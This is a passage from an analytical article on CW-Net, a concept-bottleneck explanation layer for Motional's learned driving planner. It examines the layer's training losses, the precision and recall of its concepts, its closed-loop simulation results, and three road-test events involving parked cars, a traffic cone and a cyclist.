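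Seven of the nine authors work at Motional, including its chief executive, Laura Major. Three of those seven, Tung Phan-Minh, Sang Uk Lee and Momchil Tomov, had also built DriveIRL. Wrapping a planner requires access to its embeddings, so outsiders could hardly have done this work without the company. But most of the people who assessed the explanations therefore have an interest in the planner and the method. According to The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* (2026), the authors describe CW-Net on their project page as a proof of concept and say they tested it with only one type of planner.

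### Training the two new parts

Training has two aims. The concept values should match the labels, and CW-Net should choose the trajectory that the black-box planner chose in the same scene. Kenny and colleagues express each aim as a loss, a number that is large when the network does badly, and train on the average of the two:

L = ½ (L_concept + L_choice).

In its standard form, the concept loss for one label is −ln p, where p is the probability that C assigns to the correct answer. If there is a stopped vehicle, an ASV of 0.7 gives a loss of 0.36, and an ASV of 0.2 gives a loss of 1.61.

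The choice loss is −ln of the correct candidate's probability, similar to the formula that taught DriveIRL to imitate people. For CW-Net, the correct candidate is the one the black-box planner picked, regardless of what a human driver did in that scene. CW-Net therefore learns to reproduce the planner's mistakes as well as its good decisions, which is the right target for an explanation. If R′ learned from human drivers instead, it might brake correctly in a scene where the original planner drives on, and engineers would miss the fault.

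In the invented example, the black-box planner stops for a van. When ASV is 0.7, the scores are 0.02, 0.12 and 0.36, which give stopping a probability of 40 per cent and a choice loss of 0.92. When ASV is 0.2, the probability is 24 per cent and the choice loss is 1.41. Both losses are lower at 0.7, where their average is 0.64, compared with 1.51 at 0.2.

The two losses can also conflict. Suppose the planner stops at a red light on an empty road. No vehicle is stopped, so the ASV label is 0, but R′ can choose the stop only if ASV is high, because the example has no concept for traffic lights. How training resolves the conflict depends on how far apart the scores are. Multiplying all the scores by ten doesn't change which candidate is chosen, but it makes the probabilities more extreme. Training tends to stretch the scores this way because it reduces the choice loss in every scene the network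 already gets right.

| Red light, no vehicle ahead | Concept loss | Choice loss | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASV 0.2, original scores | 0.22 | 1.41 | 0.82 |
| ASV 0.7, original scores | 1.20 | 0.92 | 1.06 |
| ASV 0.2, scores × 10 | 0.22 | 5.31 | 2.76 |
| ASV 0.7, scores × 10 | 1.20 | 0.12 | 0.66 |

With the original scores, the correct ASV of 0.2 gives the lower average loss, and CW-Net would run the red light. Stretching the scores gives the incorrect value of 0.7 the lower average loss, and CW-Net would stop at the light while the screen showed a stopped vehicle that isn't there. So weighting the two losses equally doesn't guarantee them equal influence, because either can grow much larger than the other.

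The best remedy is a longer list of concepts. If C also computed "approaching red light", R′ could stop the car for that reason and ASV could stay low. The example exaggerates the problem, since a planner with ten concepts has more ways to account for a stop than one with two. But the problem can still arise wherever the black-box planner responds to something the list doesn't cover.

Kenny and colleagues also use focal loss, though the preprint doesn't give a formula or settings for it. The usual version is

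−(1 − p)² ln p,

with the same weighting towards hard cases that DriveIRL's training used. For concept labels, its main benefit is with rare events. Take 1,000 scenes of which only 10 have a cyclist close by, and a lazy classifier that gives "close to cyclist" a value of 0.05 in all of them. Under the ordinary loss, the 990 scenes without a cyclist contribute about 51 to the total and the 10 with one contribute 30, so most of what training tries to reduce comes from scenes that the classifier already gets right. Under focal loss the 990 easy scenes contribute 0.13 and the 10 hard ones 27. Training now has a strong reason to find the cyclists.

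This focal loss can distort the percentages shown on the screen. If a concept applies in 90 per cent of a group of similar scenes, a classifier that perfectly minimised the ordinary loss would show 90 per cent, but one that perfectly minimised this focal loss would show about 69. If the concept applies in 10 per cent of the scenes, the focal-loss classifier would show about 31. Real networks are often overconfident, which may partly offset this distortion. But if Kenny and colleagues applied focal loss to the concept labels and didn't correct the values afterwards, a driver shouldn't take a displayed 70 per cent to mean that seven out of ten such warnings are right.

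### How the display is produced

Once R′ has picked a trajectory, the display shows, as percentages, the concept values that C computed for that trajectory. The display needs no separate explanation model, and the values are ready as soon as the decision is. In the example, the stop would appear as "stopped 90%, approaching stopped vehicle 70%". Several concepts can apply at once, so the percentages don't have to add up to 100.

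The screen lists the concepts' values but doesn't show what R′ did with them, so the driver has to infer which concept triggered a decision. Tomov, however, writes that if the car brakes, "it's because a given concept triggered it", and that the car can report which one. The highest percentage is the most conspicuous, but R′ may have given that concept hardly any weight. In the example, the highest value, "stopped 90%", describes what the car is about to do, while the concept below it, at 70 per cent, is the reason.

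The display also leaves out the rejected candidates, which can hide the reason for a decision. Suppose C computes a separate ASV for each candidate, 0.9 for keeping speed, 0.6 for slowing down and 0.2 for stopping, and R′ favors low values. The car stops to avoid approaching the van, but the screen shows "approaching stopped vehicle 20%". A driver would conclude that the van had little to do with the stop. She would need to see the 0.9 for keeping speed to understand that the van was the reason. How often this happens depends on how much the values vary between candidates, which engineers can check in the recordings by comparing the chosen trajectory with the runner-up.

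People also have to read the display while they supervise the car. The Rundown, citing the project page, reports that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities and that an interface for production cars would have to avoid distracting them. A warning in words would be quicker to understand, but someone would have to choose the percentage that triggers it, and drivers would no longer see a value rise from 20 to 40 before the warning appeared.

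### The parallel version

Kenny and colleagues also describe a version of CW-Net that doesn't take over the decision. The original reward layer R stays in place and drives the car, and C reads the same embeddings alongside it:

- reward = R(z)
- display = C(z)

They used this version on the road in one of their tests, which involved a parked car.

In this version, C is a probe, and overwriting its values doesn't change how the car drives. Tomov's statement that the explanations directly determine how the car drives applies only to the main version. The same is true of MIT News' statement that CW-Net forces the last part of the planner to use the concepts.

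The parallel version has advantages for a company. The car drives exactly as it did before, so engineers don't have to show that a new reward layer is safe. They can also add a concept or retrain C without changing how the car drives. The red-light conflict disappears too. Without R′, stops don't have to be explained by the available concepts, so C can presumably learn from the labels alone, and nothing pushes ASV up when the road is empty.

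Its explanations are weaker, but better grounded than those of a separate model with its own camera, because C gets its information from the same embedding that R uses. If the screen shows a stopped vehicle when the road is empty, C has classified a pattern in the planner's own embedding as a stopped vehicle, and the engineers know to search in the encoders or in C. To find out whether that pattern made the car stop, they still have to alter the embedding and check whether R selects a different trajectory.

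## How accurate CW-Net's concepts are and how well it still drives

Kenny and colleagues tested CW-Net on recorded data. In simulation, it drove almost exactly as well as the black-box planner it was trained to copy. But many of its concept values were wrong when checked against the labels in data held back from training.

### How the simulation works

The simulator and its recordings come from nuPlan, a benchmark that Motional also helped build. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) reports that nuPlan contains 1,282 hours of manual driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. Software tracked the objects around the car and sorted the recordings into 73 types of scenario.

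In an open-loop test on these recordings, the car follows the human driver's path whatever the planner proposes, and the score measures how close the proposals come to that path. In a closed-loop test, the simulator moves the car along the planner's own trajectory, and the planner has to continue from wherever the car ends up. Suppose a planner steers 10 centimetres too far to the right every second. In an open-loop test, each proposal is slightly off, but the car stays on the human driver's path, so the errors don't add up. In a closed-loop test, the car is a metre off after ten seconds, possibly in a position that never occurred in the training data.

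Open-loop and closed-loop tests can rank planners in opposite orders. In Karnchanachari and colleagues' tests, Urban Driver, the learned planner that Heim and colleagues later drove on a track, scored 0.90 out of 1 in open loop but 0.67 in closed loop. A simple rule-based planner that follows the lane and keeps its distance scored 0.30 in open loop and 0.76 in closed loop. *LHPF* (2024), which proposes another learned planner, also reports minimal correlation between open-loop and closed-loop results. Kenny and colleagues ran their simulations in closed loop, which is more informative.

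Closed-loop traffic is still artificial. The other vehicles either repeat their recorded movements or follow a simple rule that adjusts their speed to whatever is ahead. Pedestrians and cyclists always repeat the recording, so a simulated cyclist never brakes or swerves because of the car. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaces the rule-based vehicles with learned ones to make the traffic more realistic. *CaRL* (2025) reports that one rule-based planner scores above 92 out of 100 on the original nuPlan benchmark with both recorded and rule-based traffic, so a good average there is weak evidence that a planner can handle difficult situations.

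### How well the two planners drove

For the black-box planner, Kenny and colleagues give these results, which are the same in *Nature* as in the 2024 preprint:

| Situation | Progress, compared with the human driver | Runs without a collision | Distance from the human's path after 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a lane or slowing from high speed | over 93% | over 90% | under 1 m |
| Starting from a stop | 74% | 81% | 1.2 m |

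The researchers call the overall results competitive with the top entries in a public nuPlan contest and the performance from a stop "slightly lacking". That understates the problem, since there were 19 collisions in 100 runs from a stop, about twice as many as in the other situations. The cause may lie in the training data. A stationary car in a recording is usually still stationary a moment later, so a planner that imitates people can do well in training by staying put. It also gets relatively few examples of drivers starting to move.

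CW-Net differed from the planner inside it by less than 1 per cent on every measure. This shows that CW-Net copied that planner well, including its trouble with starting from a stop. Tomov describes the result as a comparison with "top autonomous driving algorithms", which makes it sound stronger than it is.

### What equal averages can hide

Two planners can have the same average and still behave differently. If each collides in 100 of 1,000 runs but they share only 50 of those collisions, both are 90 per cent collision-free, yet in 100 runs one crashes and the other doesn't. For an explanation method, measuring how often CW-Net and the original planner choose the same candidate in the same scene would be more informative than comparing their averages.

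Rare situations hardly affect an average. If CW-Net crashed in all five runs that involved, say, a fallen ladder, and the original planner crashed in none of them, the collision-free rate would fall from 90 to 89.5 per cent, which is still a difference of less than 1 per cent. Good results in a handful of runs don't prove much either. A planner that fails in 14 per cent of encounters with some hazard has about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 20 of them without failing.

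CW-Net's training makes differences more likely in rare situations than in common ones, because an unusual scene contributes little to the average loss that the new reward layer was trained to minimise. The frozen parts don't help much, because they learned from only 80 hours of human driving. A situation that comes up once in every 100 hours has a 45 per cent chance of never appearing in 80.

Karnchanachari and colleagues also left night and heavy rain out of the benchmark. These conditions make driving harder, but they would also have made the object tracking less reliable. The tracking software also used later parts of the recording, which a car on the road wouldn't have. When they added realistic errors to the positions and sizes of objects, Urban Driver's closed-loop score fell from 0.67 to 0.64. Changing the city lowered the score much more. A version trained only on Las Vegas scored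 0.57 there and 0.18 in Singapore, where traffic drives on the left.

### Four ways to count errors

To count the errors of the concept classifier C, an evaluator picks a threshold, often 0.5, and treats every value above it as a "yes". Four measures are common:

- *Accuracy* is the share of all answers that are right, whether "yes" or "no".
- *Precision* is the share of "yes" answers that are right.
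- *Recall* is the share of the scenes with the concept that get a "yes".
- *F1* combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R), so it is high only when both are high.

Kenny and colleagues tested C on 5 per cent of each of their two datasets. Averaged over the concepts, accuracy was 54 per cent, precision 23 per cent, recall 77 per cent and F1 0.31.

If a concept is present in 5 of every 100 scenes and C recognises it with the average precision and recall, C finds about 4 of the 5 scenes and raises about 13 false alarms. A driver who sees the concept light up would therefore usually be wrong to believe it. MIT News nevertheless writes that the large dataset lets CW-Net identify concepts "accurately in a wide range of settings".

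Accuracy is misleading in this example. C gets 86 of the 100 scenes right, but a classifier that always output "no" would get 95 right without ever finding the concept. The reported mean accuracy is far below 86 per cent, which suggests that false alarms are often more frequent than in the example. A concept with exactly the average accuracy, precision and recall would be present in about 16 of 100 scenes, and C would output "yes" in 55, correctly in 13 and wrongly in 42. No actual concept has to match all the averages, but the calculation shows how often an average concept might be detected when it is absent.

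Precision is also hard to judge without knowing how common the concept is. If a concept is present in 5 per cent of scenes, a precision of 23 per cent means that a "yes" makes it almost five times as likely to be present. If it is present in 16 per cent, a "yes" makes it only 1.4 times as likely, and if it is present in 23 per cent, C does no better than random guessing.

Some of the false alarms may be harmless. The label CLOSE ("close to another vehicle") applies when the car is within 3 metres of another vehicle. If a van is 3.2 metres away and C outputs "yes", the evaluation counts an error, though a driver would probably also call the van close.

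### Which concepts worked

The averages combine very different scores. SLOW had an F1 of 0.82, while BIKE ("close to cyclist") was near zero. In the larger dataset, SLOW means the car is driving at 1 to 2 metres per second. C should recognise this easily because its input includes the car's trajectory, but the driver can also feel the speed or read it from the speedometer.

Many of the other concepts also describe what the car is doing or where it is. The smaller dataset has LEFT, RIGHT, STRAIGHT, STOP, SLOW, INTERSECTION, CLOSE and ASV (approaching stopped vehicle). The larger one adds FAST, STOP SIGN, TRAFFIC LIGHT, PEDESTRIAN, FOLLOWING (another vehicle), BIKE and PUDO (a zone where passengers get in and out). Concepts about other road users tend to be the most useful for explaining an unexpected stop, but Kenny and colleagues note that two of these, CLOSE and PEDESTRIAN, have poor precision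 and relatively high recall.

CW-Net can match the original planner's driving even though many of the concept values it uses are wrong. One possible explanation is that precision and recall only count yes-or-no answers, while the reward layer uses the exact values. If CLOSE is 0.3 too high for every candidate in every scene, it will cause many false alarms, but the reward layer can learn to correct for the constant error and still rank the candidates well. A less welcome explanation is leakage, in which the values carry useful information that their names don't cover.

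A value that is usually too high also needs a higher threshold. In their later work with recordings from public roads, Kenny and colleagues used thresholds derived from the earlier tests on a private track. They counted ASV and PEDESTRIAN as active above 0.5, but CLOSE only above 0.94. A driver who saw "close to another vehicle 80%" would naturally think that the concept was active, although 80% is below the team's threshold. A display could avoid this by rescaling the values or by showing a concept only when its value passes its threshold.

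### The same values on a track and in the city

Kenny and colleagues also compared the distributions of concept values on the private track and on public roads in Las Vegas. They used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far, on average, the values in one set would have to move to match the other set. For example, if three readings are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 on the track and 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 in the city, only one has to move, by 0.1, so the distance averaged over all three is about 0.03.

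They found no meaningful change, although the tests were more than a year apart and used different cars and software. They take this as evidence that CW-Net is robust. The result suggests that the new software didn't disrupt the classifier, but it is poor evidence that the concepts are accurate, because a classifier that gave CLOSE a high value everywhere would pass the same test. If city streets have more vehicles within 3 metres than the track does, an accurate classifier should produce high values more often on the streets, and a stable distribution would be a reason for concern. To tell these cases apart, engineers would have to label a sample of scenes from each place and compare the error rates.

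### Can a badly recognised concept be useful?

Kenny and colleagues offer two arguments that the low scores matter less than they seem to. The first is that better networks learn to separate more concepts on their own, so companies with more advanced planners are unlikely to have this problem. That may well be right, but much of the research they cite concerns language models. A planner is trained to choose trajectories, and in ordinary traffic it can do that without keeping every distinction a person would want to see on a display.

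Their second, more interesting argument is that concepts with low accuracy "are often particularly useful". If CW-Net can't distinguish red traffic lights from green ones, that could reveal why the car fails to stop at a red light, perhaps because the training data had too few traffic lights. This argument holds when C fails because the planner's embedding lacks the information. But C can also fail when the embedding contains the information, for example because there were too few labelled examples or the labelling rule was poor. The planner then has no blind spot, at least not before CW-Net is added.

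The consequences of C's errors depend on which version of CW-Net is running. In the main version, they can cause driving errors. If C misses a pedestrian whom the encoders registered, CW-Net may drive on where the original planner would have stopped. The low value then rightly warns of a problem with the car, but it misleads engineers looking for faults in the original planner. In the parallel version, the original reward layer may respond correctly to the pedestrian while the screen shows a low value, and the driver will suspect a blind spot that doesn't exist. This may only make her more careful, but she will trust the display less once she notices that the car stops for pedestrians anyway.

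A single reading isn't enough for a driver to tell these cases apart. With a recall of 77 per cent, C misses a concept in about one of every four scenes where it applies, so one low value when a pedestrian is visible is not unusual. If the errors were independent, three misses in a row would happen only about one time in 80, but they probably aren't independent when the pedestrian and the street are the same each time. Repeated misses are a good reason to be careful and to report the problem, but they don't show whether the fault is in the planner or in C.

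Engineers can find out by deleting the pedestrian from a recorded scene's object list, running the network again and comparing the embeddings. If every candidate's embedding stays exactly the same, nothing about the pedestrian reaches the part that scores the candidates, so the planner can't be responding to that pedestrian. If the embeddings change but the PEDESTRIAN value hardly does, some information reached the embeddings and C failed to turn it into the concept. The engineers can then train a stronger classifier on the same embeddings to see whether it does better.

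The low values for BIKE reflected a real blind spot in the planner. The perception system detected cyclists, but when the team investigated the values after a road test, they found that the planner had not been set up to receive those detections.

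## What the concepts revealed in three tests with a real car

The road test that exposed this blind spot was one of three events with a real car that Kenny and colleagues describe. In each event, the car stopped, the safety driver formed a belief about why, and CW-Net's display suggested that the belief was wrong. The team then looked for the actual cause, and their findings were much more conclusive for the cyclist than for the other two events.

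### The car, the crew and Lab2Car

The team installed CW-Net in a Motional robotaxi and drove it on closed sites, where a crew can remove one object and drive the same stretch again. That is hardly possible on a street where the traffic changes every few seconds. The crew were a safety driver, a support engineer and a researcher, and a screen showed the concept activations as percentages while the car was moving.

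Tomov writes that the team also collected data on public roads around Las Vegas. According to The Rundown, a person rather than CW-Net drove the car during those recordings.

The planner's trajectory didn't go straight to the steering and brakes. It first passed through Lab2Car, the layer that corrects unsafe trajectories. Heim and colleagues describe how it sets its limits:

1. Lab2Car fits a smooth curve through the planner's trajectory.
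2. It works out where other road users are, or will soon be, in relation to that curve. It also marks the areas where the car can't drive.
3. For each moment of the next few seconds, it limits how far along the curve the car may be and how far it may move to either side.

Suppose the planner's trajectory keeps the car at 10 metres per second, which would take it 40 metres along the curve in four seconds. If Lab2Car predicts that a cyclist will be crossing the curve at 25 metres by then, it sets a limit short of that point, and the car brakes even though the planner's trajectory doesn't slow down.

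The Lab2Car layer has a large effect on how a car drives. Heim and colleagues simulated the learned planner Urban Driver in 1,602 recorded scenarios. When Lab2Car followed the planner's trajectory and ignored all obstacles, the car had 57 front collisions per 1,000 runs and covered 215 metres on average. When Lab2Car applied limits for obstacles, front collisions fell to 8 per 1,000 runs, but the average distance fell to 136 metres. Much of the slowing down can therefore come from Lab2Car. A driver can't feel whether Lab2Car or the planner slowed the car, and CW-Net's percentages describe only the planner.

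### The parked cars

In one event, the car stopped near some parked cars and did not drive on. The driver attributed the stop to a pickup zone, but the display showed a high value for CLOSE, the concept for another vehicle within 3 metres. When the crew repositioned the car, it drove on.

The high value for CLOSE was probably accurate, since there were vehicles nearby. It is less clear whether they caused the car to stop. CW-Net was running in its parallel version, so CLOSE did not influence the choice of trajectory.

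The evidence for the parked-car explanation therefore depends on the repositioning, which changed the car's distance to the parked cars but may also have changed its heading, its place in the lane and its distance to the pickup zone. The test counts against the driver's explanation only if the car was still in the zone when it drove off.

The planner may also have been stuck for a reason largely unrelated to its surroundings. It already had trouble starting from a stop in simulation, and any change of position might have been enough to get it moving. Similarly, in Heim and colleagues' track tests, Urban Driver repeatedly got stuck after stopping because it kept proposing to stand still. They say Lab2Car did not cause this.

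However, Lab2Car could have kept the car from moving forward in this event. A vehicle far to the side of the planned curve limits only how far the car may move sideways, but one close to the curve can also limit how far the car may drive forward. Heim and colleagues also tested Lab2Car with a classical planner that searches for an unobstructed path, and the car got stuck in one of nine narrow-gap scenarios. If Lab2Car stopped the robotaxi because the parked cars were too close, the display correctly led the driver to the parked cars but misled the driver about which part of the system had reacted to them.

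A cleaner test would leave the robotaxi where it is and move the parked cars away. The pickup zone, the heading and the position in the lane would stay the same, so if the robotaxi then set off, the parked cars would be the likely cause of the stop. To tell whether the planner or Lab2Car was responding to them, engineers could look at the trajectory the planner produced when the robotaxi stopped. If that trajectory led past the parked cars, Lab2Car was keeping the robotaxi from moving.

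The difference may not matter much to the driver. If she now believes the car needs more room next to parked vehicles, she can get it moving again by giving it more room, whichever part of the system stopped it. But an engineer who drew the same conclusion might spend a week retraining a planner that was working correctly.

The available concepts also limited what the display could show. Of the two lists in the 2024 preprint, only the longer one has a concept for pickup zones. With the shorter list, the display could not have supported the driver's guess even if the guess had been right.

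### The traffic cone

In another event, the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone, and the driver concluded that the cone was the problem. The display showed a peak in the concept "approaching stopped vehicle" (ASV), although there was no vehicle ahead. The crew then removed the cone and drove the stretch again, but the car still stopped.

Here the main version of CW-Net was driving, so ASV could affect the decision, which makes its reading more relevant than the one for the parked cars. But the reading alone did not contradict the driver. Neither list has a concept for traffic cones. If the original planner stopped for cones, CW-Net might have learned in training to raise ASV whenever a cone stood in the road, as in the red-light example. A driver who saw the peak in ASV could reasonably have thought the car was mistaking the cone for a vehicle.

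Removing the cone showed that the car didn't need it to stop there, so the driver could now expect a stop at that spot with or without one. It also suggested that the car might drive past a cone elsewhere without trouble, which the crew could check by putting the same cone on another stretch of the track.

Taking the cone away ruled it out as the cause of the stop but did not establish that ASV was the cause. The remaining concepts, Lab2Car or something else at that location could also have caused it. The timing of the peak is some evidence for ASV, but C raises so many false alarms that a single peak during a stop could easily be a coincidence. If ASV peaked at the same spot on every run, coincidence would be unlikely, but something at that spot might still be causing both the peak and the stop.

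Kenny and colleagues also report a problem with the trajectory generator that complicates the case for ASV. If the generator produces no good trajectory for driving on, the car will stop even if the reward layer works perfectly.

The stop might then have caused the high ASV. ASV can differ between candidates, and the screen shows its value only for the winner. In the recordings, people who brake to a stop mid-lane are usually behind another vehicle, so C may have learned to associate such braking with a stopped vehicle. If a faulty generator then left the car with a trajectory that brakes, the braking would raise ASV even on an empty road.

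The values for the rejected candidates would help decide between these explanations. If the generator proposed a normal trajectory for driving on, and ASV was high for that candidate too, then the planner had a way forward and scored it badly in a scene that it represented as having a stopped vehicle. But if ASV was high only for the candidates that stop, C was probably responding to the braking.

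Engineers can also test ASV directly by lowering it for every candidate in the recording and rescoring them with R′. If the car would still stop, they should look at the other concepts and at what the generator proposed.

Tomov writes more confidently that the planner was "hallucinating" a stopped vehicle because of its past training data. This can be right only if the perception system did not report a vehicle, because a planner that brakes for a false detection is working as intended. A link to the training data would need its own evidence, such as recorded scenes that resemble this place and contain a stopped vehicle. Removing the cone does not show what the perception system reported or whether the training data was responsible.

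Even if ASV was not the cause, the display was useful. The Rundown reasonably points out that such readings help engineers choose their next test. Someone who sees only that the car stopped next to a cone has little reason to suspect anything but the cone. The ASV reading gave the crew another possible explanation and a reason to remove the cone. Tomov says the explanation helped the researchers eventually resolve the fault.

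### The cyclist

In the third event, according to MIT News, the car consistently stopped when it approached a cyclist, and the safety driver assumed this was because it had detected the cyclist. But the display showed BIKE ("close to cyclist") at less than 1 per cent.

This reading was a reason for doubt, but it had several possible explanations:

- The perception system might have missed the cyclist.
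- It might have detected the cyclist without the planner receiving the information.
- The planner might have received the information and lost it in its encoders.
- The embedding might have contained the cyclist, and C might have failed to recognise the pattern.

The last explanation was a serious possibility, because C had hardly ever identified cyclists correctly in the validation data.

The later analysis showed that perception had detected the cyclist but the detection never reached the planner, so neither the encoders nor C could have lost it.

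BIKE also couldn't show what had stopped the car. A planner with no information about a cyclist can still brake at the right place for another reason, such as a stop sign. The follow-up found that the planner's trajectories were unsafe and that a backup system was overriding them. Heim and colleagues had investigated a similar question by replaying recordings of their own track tests with different settings. The replays confirmed that Urban Driver's trajectory would have led to a collision and that Lab2Car's full limits would have prevented it.

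The published accounts differ on how much the display revealed. According to MIT News, the explanations showed that the planner was not properly configured for the cyclist and that it had chosen a trajectory that would have caused a collision. Tomov writes that the display showed the planner was not basing its decisions on the cyclist, and that later analyses uncovered the backup system's role in the braking. The Rundown reports only that a low value raised doubts and prompted caution before investigators established the full cause. The Rundown's version is the most plausible, because a low percentage next to "close to cyclist" could also have been C's mistake, and the percentage contains no information about the planner's configuration or the brakes.

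It is also unclear which system braked. Tomov calls it a safety backup system, and MIT News calls it an emergency braking procedure. Neither names Lab2Car, but it could have braked the car, since it takes road users into account even when the planner does not. The difference matters for the driver because Lab2Car plans several seconds ahead and can slow the car down early, whereas emergency braking normally begins only when a collision is close. MIT News says the braking started when the car got too close, which fits an emergency system better.

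Tomov reports that the display made the driver more cautious around the cyclist. MIT News adds that a driver who knows about the fault could slow down or switch to manual driving sooner.

A driver who waits to see whether the backup system works will find out too late to help. Suppose the car is driving at 10 metres per second towards a cyclist standing in its lane. Emergency braking at 6 m/s² stops the car in about 8 metres, so the backup system can wait until the cyclist is little more than 8 metres away. A driver who takes one second to react travels 10 metres before she starts to brake, so she has to decide when the cyclist is still more than 18 metres away.

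A planner that had detected the cyclist and braked gently, at 2 m/s², would start to slow down 25 metres away. If the driver believes the planner has detected the cyclist, she will probably wait a little longer for it to brake, but if she knows it hasn't, she can brake at 25 metres herself.

The driver was right to be careful even though the car had stopped every time. If the backup and a working planner each failed independently in one of every 100 encounters, both would fail together only once in 10,000. With a planner that doesn't know about cyclists, the backup is the only automatic protection, so the car would fail once in 100. Someone who watched ten encounters would still have about a 90 per cent chance of seeing ten safe stops.

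BIKE is also close to zero when no cyclist is nearby, so a driver has to compare the value with the view through the windscreen to notice this kind of warning. She is more likely to notice a high value than a low one in a list of ten. A display could make the mismatch obvious by showing what perception has detected next to the concept values. In this event, it would have shown a detected cyclist beside a BIKE value of less than 1 per cent.

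Engineers could have found the fault without concepts. Comparing the planner's trajectory with the one the car drove, as Heim and colleagues recommend, would have shown that something was overriding the planner near the cyclist. A list of the planner's inputs would have shown that cyclists were missing. Both checks are simple, and a company should run them before using a planner near cyclists. BIKE's advantage was that the person at the wheel could see it during the drive, and it identified the road user that the engineers needed to investigate.

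### How much three events can show

Three events are too few to tell how often the display helps. A display that pointed towards the right cause in only half of unexpected stops would still have a one in eight chance of doing so three times in a row. Kenny and colleagues also had some choice over what to present, and the preprint leaves out a fourth event.

The missing cases matter because C produces many false alarms. A crew that watched these percentages for hours must have seen many wrong values, and some of them probably coincided with stops that had other causes. To judge the display fairly, we would need a list of every unexpected stop, with what the driver believed, what the screen showed and what the engineers found. An engineer who had not seen the concept values would have to determine the cause, because it is easy to find an explanation that fits a number already on the screen.

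The team chose this planner partly because it behaved in surprising ways, which made sense for a first test of an explanation method. But a planner that is missing an entire category of road user is an unusually easy case. A more mature planner is likely to have subtler faults. For example, it might notice cyclists in general but underestimate how fast some of them are moving, and BIKE could then be high just before a collision.

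The display alone may not explain the change in the driver's behaviour. The driver went through the same situation several times with a researcher and a support engineer, and people often become more careful on a test track after a car has behaved oddly. A comparison would need other drivers to face the same cyclist without seeing the concept values, and each driver would have to say beforehand what the car will do. The team later based online studies with many more people on these events.

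Most of the authors work for Motional, which built the planner and developed CW-Net with MIT, so they have an interest in a good result. They did publish embarrassing faults in the planner, which counts in their favour, but it was an experimental version that Motional had already moved on from. An outside team could repeat the cone and cyclist tests in a few days if Motional lent it a car and gave it access to the recordings.

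## Concepts and written reasons in other driving models

CW-Net's planner starts from a list of road users, so simple rules about their positions and speeds could label its training data. Models that work directly from camera images have no such list and need another source of concepts. Some newer models also generate a written reason before they plan a path. This reason can mention anything, even a mattress in the road, but the model may not use it to plan the path. Similarly, a planner may not use the concepts that a probe displays.

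### Affordances and labelled reasons

An early approach was to reduce the camera image to a few measurements, called affordances, and use those to drive. *Affordance-based Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving* (2021) gives three examples: the distance to the vehicle ahead, the distance to the nearest stop sign and the state of the nearest traffic light. Sauer and colleagues built a system of this kind that also follows directions such as "turn left" (*Conditional Affordance Learning for Driving in Urban Environments*, 2018). They tested it only in CARLA, a driving simulator, and report that it drove significantly better there than earlier systems.

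Such a system is effectively a concept bottleneck, because a controller drives from the affordances. People can easily check a value such as "vehicle ahead: 12 metres" because it has a clear correct answer. But a hand-made list leaves out whatever its designers didn't think of. The team behind the 2021 system hopes eventually to drop hand-made affordances so that the system can handle more varied situations, but this would also mean giving up the names.

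Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Object-induced Action Decision for Autonomous Vehicles*, collected reasons instead of measurements. Their dataset, BDD-OIA, labels scenes from driving videos with four actions (move forward, stop or slow down, turn left, turn right) and the reasons for them. *Development and testing of an image transformer for explainable autonomous driving systems* (2021) lists 21 reasons, such as "traffic light is green" and "obstacle: person". The dataset contains 22,924 five-second clips, but the original protocol uses only the last frame of each, according to *VLMs Guided Interpretable Decision Making for Autonomous Driving* (2025).

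The labels cover every action possible in a scene, including those the driver didn't take. Xu and colleagues object that earlier datasets recorded only the driver's choice, which made it look like the only option. With their labels, a network can learn to output the reason the car can't turn left. DriveIRL's scores could not provide this kind of explanation for lane changes.

A network that learns to predict actions and reasons together may still not use the reasons to choose the action. Koh and colleagues' bird classifier with concepts as a side task had the same weakness. Later researchers used fixed logical rules to derive the action from the reasons. In *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024), for example, the car can't turn left if there is no lane on the left, an obstacle in the way or a solid line. But a network that mistakes every solid line for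 an obstacle still gets the action right, because either one rules out the turn. If it learns only from the correct actions, nothing in its training will correct this mistake, which researchers call a reasoning shortcut.

### A concept bottleneck on video

In *Driving through the Concept Gridlock*, Echterhoff, Yan and colleagues (2023) used whole sentences as concepts. They asked the language model GPT-3.5 to list traffic scenarios, added scene descriptions from nuScenes (a public dataset of city driving) and removed duplicates. This left 643 sentences, such as "a photo of a car driving on a highway". CLIP, the model that places pictures and text in one embedding space, then measured how similar each video frame was to each sentence, so nobody had to label the frames. A Longformer, a network for long sequences, took these similarities as input frame by frame and predicted the steering angle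 and the distance to the vehicle ahead.

The team used part of a 33-hour collection of mostly highway commutes around San Francisco and 250 city scenes from nuScenes, each 20 seconds long. They compared the concepts with ordinary image features fed to the same Longformer, and with GapFormer, an earlier model without concepts. The table shows the average errors.

| Model | Highway: distance | Highway: steering | City: distance | City: steering |
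|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 0.97 m | 0.70 | 4.21 m | 1.89 |
| ResNet features | 3.79 m | 0.03 | 26.5 m | 5.87 |
| Vision-transformer features | 5.23 m | 0.06 | 1.31 m | 3.75 |
| CLIP image features | 7.95 m | 0.03 | 5.46 m | 0.57 |
| GapFormer | 0.28 m | 0.08 | 0.74 m | 0.57 |

Echterhoff and colleagues call the concept model competitive, which is fair for distances on the highway, at least against the other Longformer models. Its steering error on the highway is more than ten times theirs, probably because sentences about traffic contain little information about how sharply the lane bends. GapFormer did better than the concept model on all four measures.

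Other results suggest that the sentences matter less than they seem to. When the team kept only 48 randomly chosen sentences, the distance error in the city fell from 4.21 metres to 0.02. Comparing small images with 48 random sentences could not give a distance accurate to two centimetres. The Longformer also receives the car's earlier speeds, steering angles and measured distances to the vehicle ahead, so it could get close by repeating the last measurement. This sensor history bypasses the concepts in the same way as the residual in Yuksekgonul and colleagues' networks. Chance may also play a part, because the final test used only 25 of the 250 scenes.

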